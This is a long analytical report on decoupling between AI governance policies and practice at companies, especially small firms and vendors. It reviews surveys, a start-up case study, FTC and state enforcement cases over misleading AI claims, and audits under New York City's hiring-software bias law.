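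Respondents who reported a company policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices, which counts against the view that such policies are always empty. The phrase "up to fourteen times more likely" in the study's summary overstates the largest effect, an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If 5% of people without a policy do such testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 0.76, or a probability of 43%, which is between eight and nine times as high. The same people reported both the policy and the practice, and someone who thinks well of an employer may overstate both.

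Some of the answers in that survey contradict one another. When the researchers asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 76.57% chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, and 27.39% chose "none". These add up to nearly 104%, so at least 12 of the 303 respondents must have chosen both. People click through online surveys quickly, but a dozen careless answers would not change the main results.

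UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation instead analyzed information that nearly 3,000 companies had made public. This avoids hasty answers but measures only what companies disclose. A company that publishes nothing about bias reviews may not do any, or it may do them and see no reason to tell outsiders, as some of the Swiss textile firms did with their labor standards. A published commitment also doesn't show that anyone carries it out.

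### Is the "gap" a misleading picture?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle requires while they build a system, and that many of the decisions involved look technical. They reject the assumption, made in everything so far, that a company first has a principle and then either follows it or does not. If they are right, people who describe a gap between principle and practice are treating a disagreement about what responsible work means as a failure to do it.

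Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors. Developers must decide, for example, which features of an online escort advertisement count as signs of trafficking, though earlier research had found the same features in advertisements for consensual sex work. The choice affects whom the police investigate, and a principle such as "be fair" does not settle it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel picked this field because the people in it share a commitment to ending exploitation, which makes commercial pressure a less likely explanation for their differences. They found that even sincere commitments led people to build some concerns into their systems and narrow, postpone or drop others.

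The objection is persuasive when principles are vague. The engineers who asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85% were not breaking a fairness principle, because nobody had decided what it required. The many studies in which practitioners found guidance too abstract also support the objection. But it is much weaker when a policy names an action. People can disagree about what a good bias review would contain and still agree that the invented firm didn't do one.

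Ahlawat and colleagues found that giving ethics staff more authority made a large difference, which suggests that differing ideas of responsibility are not the main obstacle at large companies. During elections, periods of public unrest and scandals, companies let ethics staff impose fixes with much less resistance from product teams. A company lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule reluctant executives. One product manager said that without a legal risk, there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it would seriously hurt the product.

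The test is imperfect because a scandal gives reviewers more authority and also makes a harm easier to recognize, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel would expect to change what people do. The lawyer's case is harder for them to explain, since a legal requirement can compel a product team that still sees no ethical problem. At large technology companies, authority and incentives therefore seem to account for much of the failure to act on known problems. The objection is more useful for explaining which problems people notice.

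## What is known about small and mid-sized firms?

No published study appears to compare a small firm's AI policy with what an independent observer saw its staff do. Researchers have asked founders how they behave and employees whether a policy exists, and one start-up's governance officer has studied the company from the inside. Limited access partly explains this gap. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) pointed out that studies of people who build machine-learning systems usually draw on big technology companies and universities because these are easier for researchers to reach. *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), a research agenda, still listed as an open question whether AI start-ups' ethical principles lead to practices such as turning down business or holding audits.

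### Start-ups and the cost of their principles

In early 2021, Bessen, Impink and Seamans asked 3,790 AI start-ups around the world whether they had ethical principles for AI and whether the principles had ever had negative consequences for them. *Ethical AI Development* (2022) reports 225 replies, a response rate of 6%. The firms had 36 employees on average and 250 at most, so nearly all were small or mid-sized by the EU's limit on staff numbers. Of the 160 firms in the main results, 93 (58%) had principles.

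Of those 93 firms, 37 said their principles had led them to turn down business, 33 to stop using some training data and 10 to dismiss an employee. Bessen and colleagues give these as 23%, 21% and 7% of all firms, but only firms with principles could answer yes. Among those firms, the shares are about 40%, 35% and 11%.

More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of these steps. According to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 40% had never taken any. That figure must refer to the firms with principles. If it referred to all 160 firms, only 29 firms with principles could have taken any of these steps, fewer than the 37 that turned down business.

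A start-up may follow its principles without ever taking a costly step because of them, since it may never have met a doubtful customer, and one that turned down a single customer may have ignored its principles the rest of the time. The answers also came from founders and executives, and Bessen and colleagues warn that some firms might have taken the same steps without any principles. Still, the steps they asked about are expensive for young firms, which have no slack resources to absorb such costs, as Impink (2024) noted in *AI Startups and Ethics*. A firm's report that it took one of these steps is therefore better evidence of practice than a statement that it takes ethics seriously.

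About 75% of start-ups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. Both figures are above the overall average of 58%, so they must come from a different subset of the replies. Larger start-ups were also much more likely to have dropped data or dismissed someone, although smaller firms have fewer people to dismiss.

An older Finnish study seems to show a much wider gap. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, including one person at each of two companies with fewer than 25 employees. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organization, but that their AI development practices did not take ethics into account.

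But the development lead at one of the small companies, which made healthcare software, said the team thought less about ethics because strict medical regulations already settled such matters. That company had controls but did not call them ethics. The interviews were about tools and methods, not written policies, so they show a gap between opinion and practice but not whether anyone ignored a policy.

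Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, did find a different kind of decoupling, between what entrepreneurs told outsiders and how they worked. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American start-ups, which they selected by funding instead of headcount. Each firm had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond its Series B, usually the second large round of venture funding. Many of the entrepreneurs thought "AI" had no precise meaning but used the word anyway because investors and clients responded to it. In their daily work, many valued scientific rigor, so the work could be more careful than the sales pitch. The finding is about marketing claims, but a founder who adjusts the word "AI" to suit an audience could do the same with a bias policy.

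### Inside one certified start-up

The closest account of daily practice at a small AI firm is *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), co-written by Jarvers, the firm's AI governance officer. The firm makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings, and about ten people work in development and related jobs. It is certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001, the information security standard. At a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, eight of Jarvers's colleagues compared their work with 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. The paper also reports on three of the resulting actions, which the firm carried out within eight weeks.

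Before the workshop, AI governance existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One follow-up action was to tell the development team about the firm's ISO 42001 risk management, so the firm had obtained its certificate before its developers were properly familiar with that part of the system. The officer may have been running the process alone, so this doesn't prove a breach.

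For some requirements, the firm already did what was required but had no record of it. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The firm's chatbot had a name that made this clear, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. Somebody spent two hours checking and documenting this, without changing the product. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos put three of the 14 requirements entirely in this group and at least three more partly in it.

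Other requirements produced paperwork the developers did not want. They already looked for risks while debugging and reviewing code, and they thought a formal risk process would mainly serve auditors. Jarvers spent about eight hours with three developers drawing diagrams of the software's architecture. The developers judged the documentation's value beyond compliance to be "negligible", and they worried about keeping it up to date. Without updates, the diagrams will soon stop matching the software.

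The third action went better because the engineers wanted it anyway. Two developers spent a combined 32 hours installing a system that logs what the AI does. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer delivery was due. They finished in time, and engineers now use the logs to trace errors that customers report. The logs identify the customer organization but not the individual who checked a result. The Act requires logs to identify that individual for certain high-risk systems, but the firm's products are not in that category.

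Even after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. This matches what employees of much larger companies told researchers, but at this firm the person choosing between governance and product quality worked closely with the developers and could decide in a day.

The study has weaknesses as a test of decoupling. Jarvers designed the workshop and had a professional interest in its success, and his colleagues put their names on the survey forms, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no tie to the firm. The firm is unusual because it holds two certificates and was preparing for duties that do not yet apply to its products. Most importantly, the workshop compared the firm's practice with the Act, and nobody systematically compared that practice with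 the firm's own policy.

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, did fieldwork with three start-up organizations and concluded that principles and practices developed together, with no gap to bridge. This supports Do-Ngoc and Carmel's objection, and it is plausible for a firm where the same few people write the principles and the code. But all three organizations were actively revising their principles at the time. The finding probably would not hold for a firm that adopted a policy to satisfy a customer and then forgot about it.

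### Small firms that use other people's AI

Official surveys provide good counts of which firms use AI. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* reports that in OECD countries, AI use rose between 2023 and 2025 from 7% to 17.5% among small firms, from 13.6% to 29.5% among medium-sized firms, and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones. Saadeldin's *AI adoption insights* (2026) reports that 44% of small and mid-sized firms in Australia used AI in February 2026. Surveys define both "small" and "use" differently, so these figures are not directly comparable.

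The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* has the best sample of small deployers. In late 2024, the OECD ran a representative survey of more than 5,000 small and mid-sized firms in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom. At each firm, interviewers spoke to the person who knew most about its technology, often the owner or manager. They asked how the firm used generative AI, what it gained, what held it back and how it prepared employees. Those answers cannot show whether employees follow an AI policy.

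Surveys that ask about policies suggest that many small firms have none. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) surveyed people who work with AI, and 55% of all respondents reported some structured governance policy on diversity and inclusion. Among respondents at firms with 1 to 50 employees, 70% said that no such policy existed, so at most 30% of them could have worked at a firm that was ignoring one. The survey counted people instead of firms, and a firm without a diversity and inclusion policy may have another policy that covers AI.

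Frimpong and Botchey (2026) make the same distinction between absent and empty governance in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*. Many of the 351 organizations they surveyed used AI without any formal governance role, while others had a role that lacked authority or resources. They found participants partly by searching for job titles such as "responsible AI lead", so organizations with no such role may be more common than their sample suggests. They compared industries and regions but did not set out to compare small organizations with large ones.

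In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), organizations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average, compared with 47 for those with 1,000 or more. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that, in the same index, 58% of organizations were confident in their human oversight of AI but only 23% had fully implemented it.

That 35-point difference resembles decoupling, but both figures are self-reported. An organization with oversight for nine of its ten AI systems could reasonably be confident and still not count as having "fully implemented" it. The figures also cover organizations of all sizes, so they are weak evidence about small ones.

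### When staff use unapproved tools

Employees often use AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice known as "shadow AI". This counts as decoupling only if the firm has forbidden it.

*Half of business founders are leaking sensitive data*, an article on a trade website, reports a British survey of start-up founders, owners and senior executives. Half admitted putting sensitive company information into chatbots such as ChatGPT in the previous 30 days, and more than a quarter did so weekly. They seem to have known the risk, because 90% of those using AI worried that their private information could train someone else's model. The figures do not show how many of these firms had a rule against it, so they are only indirect evidence of a gap between policy and practice.

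If a small firm has a rule about AI use, the founder who breaks it may also have written it and be the only person who could enforce it. A large company can discipline an employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot. At a firm of six, employees who see the founder do the same will probably conclude that the rule does not matter.

No study of small firms seems to have established both whether a ban on AI tools existed and which tools staff used. The clearest account of shadow AI comes from a Kenyan public organization, where Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*. Employees there began using generative AI on their own initiative before formal controls were introduced, so the rules were late rather than ignored.

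### How a small firm changes what a gap looks like

In a small firm, one person often holds several jobs. At Jarvers's start-up, a single officer interpreted the law, wrote the documents and reminded everyone else. If that person leaves or spends three months on a product launch, the practice can stop even though the written policy hasn't changed. Combined roles also weaken any control that depends on a second opinion. If the invented hiring-software firm makes its chief engineer both release manager and bias reviewer, the same person will provide both signatures on the form.

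Informal review leaves few records, and asking people about it is a weak substitute because a year later they may remember more review conversations than took place.

Templates can also leave small firms with rules they cannot follow. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) offers a ready-made governance framework for small companies that develop medical AI, based on research, regulatory guidance and work with one such company, Medical Timeseries Networks. This can save a small firm a lot of legal work, but the firm still has to adapt the framework to its own staff. If a 12-person firm copies a policy that requires approval from a "model risk committee" and has no such committee, nobody can give that approval. An outsider could discover this by comparing the policy with a staff list.

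Waiting for an official template can also delay documentation. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that the European Commission had not published the simplified documentation form for smaller firms 20 months after the AI Act became law. Their start-up had to choose between writing full documentation that it might later have to redo and writing very little.

Small firms that deploy AI have to rely on vendors for much of what they know about it, and even large buyers struggle to examine how a product works internally. The OECD's survey of small and mid-sized firms, *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), found that they continued to adopt off-the-shelf AI tools, while a lack of time and skills made it harder for them to use digital tools well.

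dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, examined records of 1,757 AI uses in the US federal government. Most reported an internal approval, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards, and the researchers identified limited access to vendor-built systems as one source of the problem. A 40-person recruitment agency has far less bargaining power than a federal department, and may have to take the vendor's word, as the supermarket in the earlier example did.

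### Pressure from customers and investors

Small vendors depend on a few large customers, partners and investors. In the start-up survey, firms that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, and also about 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Part of the second difference arises because only firms with principles could report turning down business over them. Bessen and colleagues could not rule out that firms with principles were more likely to find such partners. Still, the result counts against the idea that outside pressure produces only written policies.

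The paper's results on investors are less clear. According to its summary, start-ups with institutional funding beyond the first, "seed" stage are more likely to have principles. But in the direct comparison, firms with institutional investors were about 24 percentage points less likely to have them. The positive result appears only when the analysis combines two overlapping measures of funding.

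Investors have become more interested in responsible AI. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of 56 venture capital investors expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to be more likely to succeed financially. Fehlinger's employer is one of the organizations behind the survey and promotes this kind of investment. Investors are still developing the expertise and procedures to assess such practices, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Until they have them, a start-up can satisfy an investor who asks about its practices by sending a well-written policy.

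Some customers do look further. *Confronting the Limits of Symbolic Actions* followed 28 digital health start-ups as buyers at 13 organizations challenged them, which revealed a gap between how the founders presented their products and how the products performed. These challenges are probably the closest thing to an outside check on small vendors in this research. But a hospital has a strong reason to find out whether software works with its systems and will notice if it doesn't, whereas a customer could use hiring software for years without noticing that nobody had reviewed it for bias.

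### Do small firms do more than they document?

Theory from research on corporate responsibility predicts that they do. To test it, a researcher would have to measure both what a firm has on paper and what it does, preferably at firms of different sizes, and none of the studies measures both well.

| Study | Firms | What it covers on paper | What it covers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues | AI start-ups, 36 employees on average | Whether principles exist | Costly steps, as executives reported them |
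| Vakkuri and colleagues | Two firms with fewer than 25 employees, three larger | No policies | Tools and methods, as staff described them |
| Winecoff and Watkins | 20 early-stage US start-ups | Claims to investors and clients | Daily work, as entrepreneurs described it |
| Ruster and Davis | Three start-up organizations | Principles under revision | Fieldwork on how principles and practice develop |
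| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | One start-up, about ten development staff | Documentation under the AI Act | Three actions over eight weeks, followed by the firm's own officer |
| *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* | Respondents at firms with 1 to 50 employees | Whether a policy exists | Not separated by size |
| Fifth Quadrant | 20 to 99 employees, against 1,000 or more | No separate measure | One overall score, from self-reports |

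Smaller firms less often have written principles or policies, so half of the prediction looks right, but that alone does not show that they do governance work without recording it. The Australian scores and the start-up survey both suggest that smaller firms do somewhat less of this work than larger ones. This doesn't refute the theory, because smaller firms could still do more than they document.

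Only the study of Jarvers's start-up shows unrecorded practice directly, and it also shows documents that hardly anyone used. The firm's size had little to do with which of these occurred. The developers rated a requirement as valuable when it helped users or themselves, and as a poor use of time when it seemed to serve only auditors. If other small firms behave the same way, they will do more than they document on matters such as error logs, and less on formal risk assessments.

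A hiring-software firm may or may not carry out a bias review. The review protects job applicants, who are neither the firm's customers nor its engineers, and who would rarely find out that it had not happened.

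## Have AI vendors been caught saying one thing and doing another?

Regulators have caught several vendors, mostly for exaggerating what their products could do. They have less often found that a vendor broke a promise about how it would control its AI. Most of the known cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and doesn't need a special AI law. The FTC quotes what a company told its customers, describes what it believes the company did, and alleges that the difference was misleading. It can't bring this kind of case against a firm that has made no claims about its AI.

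The cases involve two kinds of claim. Some are about how a firm governs its system, such as "We delete your photos when you close your account." A firm that keeps the photos has broken its promise, which is policy-practice decoupling. Other claims are about how well the product works, such as "Our software is 98% accurate." A false claim of this kind is not decoupling, because a firm can make one while following all its own policies.

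### The photos that Everalbum kept

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the company told customers who asked about closing an account that this would "permanently delete all photos and videos". Its privacy policy stated only that the company would try to delete a user's information as soon as possible. About 36,000 people have deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but the company deleted none of their photos until at least October 2019.

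Everalbum could tell which photos it should have deleted. Its scripts skipped deactivated accounts when collecting faces from users' photos to train its own face recognition technology. The complaint does not explain why nobody deleted the photos. Perhaps, as at the hypothetical hiring-software firm, nobody had turned the promise into a task.

The FTC also alleged that Everalbum misled users about face recognition. From July 2018, a help page told users that turning the feature on gave the company permission to use it. But the feature was on by default for users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had offered users in those four places a choice since May 2018, so it already had the software to do this for everyone. About 300,000 users eventually made a choice, and a quarter of them turned face recognition off.

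Journalists had exposed a related practice before the FTC acted. *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business* (Solon and Farivar, 2019), an NBC News report, compared the company's two websites. One offered families a place to store their pictures, while the other advertised face recognition to businesses, police and the military and promoted a collection of 13 billion photos and videos. A week after NBC News first contacted the company, it added a sentence about this use of photos to its privacy policy. Its chief executive said other recent stories had prompted the change.

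The allegation about closed accounts came from the FTC and was not in the NBC story. The FTC's complaint does not explain how the agency found out. Customers would have had difficulty discovering it themselves, because they couldn't log in to a closed account to check whether their photos were still there.

Everalbum settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to delete the photos from closed accounts within 30 days and any models it had developed with users' faces within 90 days, and confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC made the settlement final in May 2021, and the order lasts 20 years.

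### Promises about consent and age

In 2023 a small firm called MindSift, working with 1010 Digital Works, began selling a marketing service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to find likely buyers from conversations that smart devices overheard. Cox Media Group, a much larger company, resold the service to small businesses. MindSift claimed that its data came only from people who had "explicitly opted in". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift had neither obtained consent nor used any voice data, and was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It also wrote replies containing false claims for Cox to send to skeptical customers.

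There were no recordings for the opt-in promise to govern, so this case involved a product that did not exist as described rather than a governance policy that staff failed to follow. The FTC added that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised, because accepting an app's mandatory terms is not adequate consent to the use of voice data from people's homes. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each (The Desk, *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product*, 2026). The orders became final on 27 August 2026 (FTC, 2026) and last 20 years (Rijo, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, 2026).

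An Italian case is closer to decoupling. Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, stated that minors were not allowed to use it, but in February 2023 it had no means of checking users' ages. Italy's data protection authority had read press reports about the app and tested it. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for the lack of age checks and other breaches of privacy law. Because the fine was a regulator's decision rather than a settlement, it is somewhat stronger evidence than most of the American cases.

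Larger companies have been accused of breaking similar promises. In March 2026 the FTC alleged that the dating app OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million user photos to a face recognition start-up (PPC Land, *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*). Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* identifies the start-up as Clarifai. The FTC had gone to court to enforce its demand for documents in May 2022, almost four years before it filed the complaint. Few customers of a small vendor could keep up a dispute over documents for that long.

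### Products that did not work as advertised

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it for its customers' purposes. It used a free model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis and trained on abstracts of research papers. The 98.3% figure applied to academic writing. On other kinds of text, the students' best overall result was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

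If both figures came from one test of 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written, the model would have caught only 266 of the 500 AI texts, though it would have wrongly flagged only 21 of the 500 human ones. The students had published their results online, so Workado could have read them before it advertised the tool. Skipping the tests was bad practice, but the FTC did not allege that Workado had promised to run any, so this is not decoupling.

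For about five years, IntelliVision's website advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no tests to support this (*In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*). IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the public results indicated that error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The order against it lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

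The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is weaker. Pieces sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" with the same limit, written as 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The state called the rates "likely inaccurate", but Pieces maintained that they were correct and paid nothing, Healthcare Dive reported.

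A rate that low is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen notes and find no severe errors. At five minutes a note, that would take 25,000 hours. The settlement requires Pieces either to explain its metrics clearly or to have a third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The settlement does not establish the true rate.

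Three other American cases from 2024 concern claims about what a product could do. The FTC accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI security scanners detect weapons. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two small investment advisers for false claims about AI. Global Predictions could not support its claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia said it used clients' data to make its investment predictions, but it had never done so.

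Delphia's case contains rare evidence of what a company knew. In 2021 it told SEC examiners that it had not used the data, but it kept claiming in some of its marketing that it had.

### How many of these cases are decoupling?

| Company | Written claim | Alleged practice | How it came to light, where known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Closing an account deletes its photos | Kept the photos until at least October 2019 | Press report on a related practice, then the FTC's investigation | 20-year order to delete photos and models |
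| Luka | Minors may not use the chatbot | Did not check ages | Press reports and the regulator's own tests | €5 million fine in Italy |
| MindSift, 1010 Digital Works and Cox | Voice data come from people who opted in | Had no consent and no voice data | Trigger not stated in the complaint | $930,000 in total and 20-year orders |
| IntelliVision | No gender or racial bias | Had no tests to support the claim | FTC cited NIST's public results | 20-year order on future claims |
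| Workado | 98% accuracy | Relied on results for a different kind of text | FTC cited the developers' published results | Order to stop unsupported accuracy claims |
| Pieces | Severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | Rate "likely inaccurate" | State investigation | Five-year agreement without payment |
| Evolv | Scanners reliably detect weapons | Missed some weapons | Failures in schools | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
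| Delphia | Clients' data improve its predictions | Never used the data | SEC examination | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | First regulated AI financial adviser | Could not support the claim | Trigger not public | $175,000 penalty |

Only two of these nine cases, Everalbum and Luka, are decoupling in the strict sense. The Active Listening case includes a false claim about consent, but it is mainly about a product that did not do what its sellers said. The other six are about products or services, though IntelliVision is borderline because the company also claimed to have used diverse data to prevent bias, which is a claim about its own practices.

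The firms are not all small. Cox is a large media company, and Evolv is listed on the stock market. The FTC's complaints do not give the number of employees. Everalbum had raised $16 million at the end of 2017, which Solon and Farivar reported was over half of its total investment, so it had raised less than $32 million by 2019.

Two out of nine is a poor guide to how often vendors break promises about governance, because those broken promises are much harder to detect than bad products. An outsider can run a thousand texts through a text detector and count its mistakes, but cannot see whether an engineer deleted a file or reviewed a release. The hypothetical hiring-software firm would be easier to catch if it advertised its software as unbiased, because somebody could test that claim with made-up résumés.

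### What hiring vendors say in public

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, examined the websites and other public materials of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants, comparing their claims with the evidence they published. Fifteen mentioned bias at least in general terms, but only seven discussed whether their own assessments might disadvantage a protected group. Most published little about how they had checked that their assessments worked, though they may have run tests they did not publish. The study predates New York City's requirement for bias audits of some hiring tools.

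For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the source code of one vendor, pymetrics. The company said that it checked its models against the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The audit found that it did. But pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees were co-authors. A company that expected to fail would also probably not have given researchers access to its code.

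In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested two products that predict a candidate's personality, Humantic AI and Crystal, without needing a vendor's permission. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores depending on whether they submitted it as a PDF or as plain text. That is good evidence against the product, since personality does not depend on file format, but it does not show whether the company followed its own testing policy.

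In November 2024, the UK's data protection regulator reported on voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations and found that some tools guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The report did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with what each company advertised.

### Allegations, priorities and orders that may not last

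Most enforcement records contain allegations that no court has tested. Workado neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations when it settled *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), as is usual in such settlements. A small firm may settle because it did what the regulator alleges, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement. The FTC's case against IntelliVision is more convincing than Texas's case against Pieces, because the FTC refers to test results that anyone can look up, whereas Texas did not establish Pieces's error rate.

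The cases also cannot show what share of vendors mislead their customers. Regulators choose firms that have attracted complaints or press coverage, or whose claims are easy to disprove, and they do not publish a list of vendors they examined and found honest.

A change of government can also change which claims count as deceptive. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, over allegations that subscribers could use it to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the resulting order, concluding that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. This was its first action under a July 2025 White House plan that directed it to review all its final orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By a lawyer's own count in Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC reopened more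 orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, and the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. It approved the final order against Workado in August 2025 and the final orders in the Active Listening case a year later. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025, had earlier written a separate statement supporting the charge that IntelliVision misrepresented its software as unbiased. The FTC has therefore pursued false claims about products under both administrations.

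The FTC does not appear to have set aside its orders against Everalbum, IntelliVision or Workado, but its case pages are an unreliable way to check. In January 2026, the FTC's page for *Workado, LLC* still listed the case as "Pending", although the FTC reported further down the page that the order was final. Pieces' agreement with Texas was due to last five years, but the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind it on request after one year.

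An FTC proposal from July 2026 could make enforcement harder to interpret. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" an AI model's outputs to comply with state laws, such as Colorado's. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the risk arises when companies do not clearly disclose the change. A hiring vendor that adjusted its rankings to meet a state's discrimination rules could then face a federal complaint for not telling its customers, even if it had followed its own bias policy exactly.

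## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. When enforcement began on 5 July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have since searched hundreds of employers' websites for the results and still cannot tell how many employers are breaking the law, although the publication requirement should have made a missing audit easy to spot.

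### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use the software to fill jobs in the city. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, they must obtain a new audit every year and publish a summary of it. Ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city about the planned use and what the tool assesses. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

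The law places no duties on the software vendor. If the invented hiring-software firm sold its product to a supermarket chain in New York, the supermarket would be responsible for the audit. The vendor could still hire an auditor for its own product and share the results with customers. The auditor must not work for either company or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

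The published summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants in each sex and ethnic group. It also gives the share of each group that the tool selected and the number of applicants whose sex or ethnicity was unknown. This law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, which Wright and colleagues describe in *Null Compliance* (2024), this means that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose a supermarket gives the software's score 40% of the weight, work history 35% and a phone call 25%. The law would cover that use, but not the same software at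 a second supermarket that gives work history 40% and the score 35%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and applicants cannot see the weights.

### How to read an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. That is below 0.8, the usual threshold under the four-fifths rule that pymetrics used. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

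When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This method would miss the problem at the invented firm, where men and women had the same average score but men were about four times as likely to get an interview. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though it is about 0.25 at the cutoff that customers use. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of the median because employers set their own cutoffs.

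### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audit reports and notices as if they were looking for a job. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

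Eighteen of the 391 employers posted audit reports, but nobody knows how many were required to, so the share that obeyed the law is unknown. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, write that 5% of employers posted "required reports", which implies that all 391 had to post one. If only 20 of them used tools that the law covers, 18 reports would mean that 90% obeyed, and if 200 did, the figure would be 9%.

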